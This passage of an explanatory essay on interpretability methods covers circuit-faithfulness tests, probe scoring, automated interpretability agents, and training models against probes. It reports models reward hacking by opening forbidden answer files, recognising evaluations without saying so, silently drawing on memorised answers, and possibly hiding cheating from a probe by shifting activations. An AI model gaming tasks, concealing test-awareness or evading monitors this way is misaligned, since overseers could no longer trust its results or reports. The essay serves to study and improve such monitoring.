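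These tests assume that the circuit is ideal and reject it only if the data contradict that assumption, so a small sample favours the researcher's hypothesis. The equivalence test allows the circuit to outperform the model on 40% to 60% of examples. Suppose the true figure is 30%. With 3 wins in 10 examples, the circuit passes, because a circuit at the 40% limit would do this badly 38% of the time. With 60 wins in 200 examples, that probability falls to about 0.2% and the circuit fails.

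Shi and colleagues also propose tests whose null hypothesis is that the circuit falls short. In one, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no more faithful to the model than, say, 90% of random circuits. Even if the circuit beats every random circuit in the sample, the researcher needs at least 29 of them to reject this hypothesis at the 5% level, since 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. Random circuits of the same size are easy to beat, as random directions are in steering, so a pass shows only that the circuit is unusual. The researcher can make the test harder by drawing larger random circuits.

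Hand-built circuits are useful because the correct answer is known. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) extends this idea to trained agents by hiding an automaton, a simple machine with a known set of states, in their environment. A probe tries to read the current state from the agent's activations. The study scores it by

recovery = (accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the most common state) / (1 − accuracy of always guessing the most common state).

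If the most common state occurs 80% of the time, a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5. An agent can also make the state easier to predict by keeping the automaton in a few states, so the study also tests the probe on random play. Finally, the study edits the activation towards another state and checks whether the agent's action changes as the automaton's rules predict.

A researcher could test the sycophancy procedure in the same way, by training one small model to give in only when the user is wrong and another to react to any opinion. A good procedure should distinguish the two models. Passing this test would not guarantee that the procedure works on ordinary models, where sycophancy may be less distinct, but failing it would be a good reason not to trust the procedure there.

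### Automated explanations and published answers

Researchers increasingly use language models to run interpretability experiments, and then need a way to judge the models' explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuit-analysis tasks. For each component of a known circuit, the agent proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments, and revised its ideas, making an average of 14.2 requests to its experimental tools. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanation matched the one human researchers had published.

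The agent's explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a simpler system in which Claude explained a fixed set of experimental results in one go. A score based only on the final answer doesn't measure whether the agent chose experiments that could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

The published answers were not always right either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored better than one that described the head correctly.

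Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task and describe their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. The memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and mostly avoided the published paper's terms. For a different circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

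To test whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them. Accuracy on the name task changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply, so memory can't fully explain the agent's accuracy. Accuracy may have changed little before that point because the agent relied on memory or because it found the remaining signal in the noisy data.

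Haklay and colleagues suggest another measure that doesn't use published answers. They swap the weights of two heads and see how much the model's predictions change. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change little, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. They score each grouping from −1 to 1.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Fixed experiments, average |
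|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

For coloured objects, the published grouping was no better than the automatic ones by this measure. But the measure doesn't test the descriptions. A group of heads that copy names would get the same score even if the agent described them as detecting verbs. In a better test of a description, the agent would predict the results of new experiments, including some where the published explanation and its rivals lead to different predictions. For a sycophancy direction, researchers shouldn't tell the agent the expected name.

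### Unsupervised checks

Like any crossed design, the six conditions can test only the rivals that the researcher has listed. Unsupervised methods can suggest others.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are one example. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one part describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer. The model refused without mentioning a test, but the descriptions included "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated recognition of a test in more than 5% of cases, though the model rarely mentioned one.

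An open-ended reading of the sycophancy data might produce descriptions such as "the user sounds upset" or "this is an exam question". The researcher could then add examples with an upset user who is right and examples with a calm user who is wrong. An unexpected rival concept found this way is useful even if the description isn't entirely accurate, because the new examples can test it.

The descriptions alone are weaker evidence because another language model writes them. If an activation carries the details of a blackmail story, that model may describe the story as a test even if the original model had not represented it as one. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire warn in a footnote that an outside model's reports can reflect that model's own knowledge. A useful control would keep the story the same and vary only the evidence that it is a test.

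Good reconstruction doesn't establish what a feature means either, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Suppose an autoencoder stores agreement in one feature and low confidence in another. A second autoencoder could store two different mixtures of them and rebuild the activation equally well, because its decoder could undo the mixing. Requiring features to be rarely active rules out some mixtures, but several solutions can still score about the same.

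Aliased data also limit unsupervised methods. Joshi and colleagues describe one that is guaranteed to recover concepts from pairs of examples that differ in various ways, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

Confirmation bias can return when a researcher names an unsupervised feature. A researcher who compares a sycophancy direction with thousands of these features will probably find one that is fairly similar and responds to texts in which someone agrees. Naming that feature "sycophancy" and treating it as independent support for the direction is circular, because the researcher chose it for its resemblance to the direction.

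The share of neurons that seem to have one main job can depend on the rules for naming them. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but disputes that it shows a like-for-like rise in interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90%. If an auditor can count an unexpected text as a "related offshoot" after reading it, a single name will fit more neurons.

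One safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know the expected concept name the feature from one set of texts, and have a second person use that name to predict the feature's activity on another set. The second set should include near misses, such as texts in which the user is right or the model refuses to agree, so that the second person has to predict when the feature is inactive as well as when it is active.

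### Three strengths of claim

Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the theory of causation to sort claims by the evidence they need. An observation shows that an activation and a behaviour occur together. An intervention shows that changing the activation changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. A counterfactual claim concerns a particular case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a specific harmful request. At each level, they also ask whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several equally well.

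For a direction with a concept's name attached, this gives three useful strengths of claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Example | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe beats its baselines on new examples | "A linear probe at layer 20 predicts sycophantic answers." | Whether the model uses this information |
| Causally effective | Changing the direction changes the behaviour more than suitable controls do | "Subtracting the direction makes the model give in less on these prompts." | Which concept the direction represents |
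| Identified as the concept | Readings and interventions match the concept's predictions where those of its rivals differ | "The direction tracks giving in, not agreement, opinion or low confidence." | Rivals that nobody has tested |

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the last column with two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, what a researcher can identify depends on the conditions available. Researchers who say they have "identified" a concept should therefore list the rivals that their tests excluded.

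In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That result depends on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes", which they treated as a strong claim although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information. They acknowledge this and attribute the gap to unsettled terminology instead of unreliable findings, but readers still can't know which meaning an author intended. *When Does Reward Teach State?* avoids this problem by specifying that "recovers the state" means only that the state is linearly recoverable.

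### Monitors and claims about belief

Neel Nanda and others hold the pragmatic view that researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success justifies confidence in new situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. They also accept that how fully a researcher must identify a concept depends on the task. A classifier can work on a mixture of concepts as long as the two classes remain separable, whereas editing one item of knowledge requires the researcher to isolate it.

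A monitor is a classifier, so it can work through a correlate while conditions hold. Suppose that a company's sycophancy monitor really detects low confidence, with the 90% and 10% rates from the table, and that 90% of the sycophantic answers are to questions the model is unsure about. The monitor catches

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82% of them. After an update, the model also gives in on many questions it knows well, so that unsure answers make up only half of the sycophantic ones. The monitor now catches 50%, although neither the probe nor its relation to low confidence has changed. A company that knew about the correlate could watch for this by regularly checking how confident the model is when it gives in.

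An agreement probe might flag 600 conversations to find 30 sycophantic ones. That many false alarms could be acceptable if a second check takes little effort, but could make the probe useless if a person has to read every flagged conversation.

A correlate isn't enough to support a claim about what the model believes. Someone might use the same probe to argue that the model knows the user is wrong and agrees anyway. But if the probe detects low confidence, a high score suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. That score can still be useful in a monitor, but it counts against the claim about belief. To support the claim, the researcher would need evidence that the model still represents its usual answer as correct while it gives in to the user, and tests that distinguish this from agreement, doubt and following the user's lead.

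### Probes as training signals

Training on a probe puts more pressure on its interpretation than monitoring does. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, set out Goodfire's approach. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how strongly the penalty counts. An expression penalty discourages outputs or activations in which a probe detects an unwanted concept, such as cheating. A reliance penalty leaves the concept in place but discourages the model from basing its decision on it. It is the average of *ν*², where *ν* measures how much the decision changes when the activation changes along the concept's direction.

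Fel and colleagues applied a reliance penalty to sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models were trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and the penalty made that preference depend less on the sycophancy direction. Sycophancy fell with no change to the training data, and the models kept their general capabilities. Fel and colleagues also used an expression penalty against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its task to get a high score. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models had learned to open a forbidden answer file on almost every maths puzzle, and that the penalty reduced this to near zero. When the models moved on to chess, those trained without the penalty during the maths puzzles looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those trained with it.

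These results are better evidence than a probe score, because researchers don't need the probe to count how often a model opens a file. They show that the training signal was useful but don't identify the concept behind it, since a direction for file access or rule-breaking could also reduce cheating. Conversely, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) found that probe accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict whether training on the probe's score would succeed.

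The approach assumes that the direction represents the unwanted concept closely enough that penalizing it won't have harmful side effects. If the sycophancy direction mostly represents agreement, the penalty could teach the model to contradict users who are right. General capability tests may not reveal this, but the honest agreement condition would. If the direction instead represents the presence of an opinion, the model might learn to ignore useful information from the user.

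In one image experiment, Fel and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which the background completely predicted the kind of bird. The task labels therefore couldn't show whether a classifier should use the bird or the background. Penalizing reliance on the background resolved the ambiguity and raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures to the ceiling. But a background direction fitted only to pictures in which bird and background always match could equally well be a bird direction, so somebody has to supply data or knowledge that separates the two before the penalty can target the right one.

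The approach also assumes that the probe keeps measuring the same thing as the model changes. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes two ways of using a probe score. Adding it to a reinforcement-learning reward encourages the model to produce outputs with better scores. Adding it directly to the loss also sends gradients through the probe, so training can lower the score of an unchanged output by changing the activation. The model could then keep cheating while the probe detects less of it.

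Fel and colleagues found that the concept could move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't read. The original probe remained largely reliable when they blocked gradients through the score. Allowing those gradients in the reward-hacking experiment badly damaged the probe, even though cheating had fallen. A refitted linear probe recovered the concept in most settings. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, which describes earlier work on reducing hallucinations, also reported that its probe remained usable as a monitor after training.

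A refitted probe needs new labelled examples. If these are again neutral answers and answers that give in, the original confounders return. The researcher should therefore rerun all six conditions after training, with both the original and the refitted probe, and measure separately how often the model gives in to users who are wrong and how often it agrees with users who are right.
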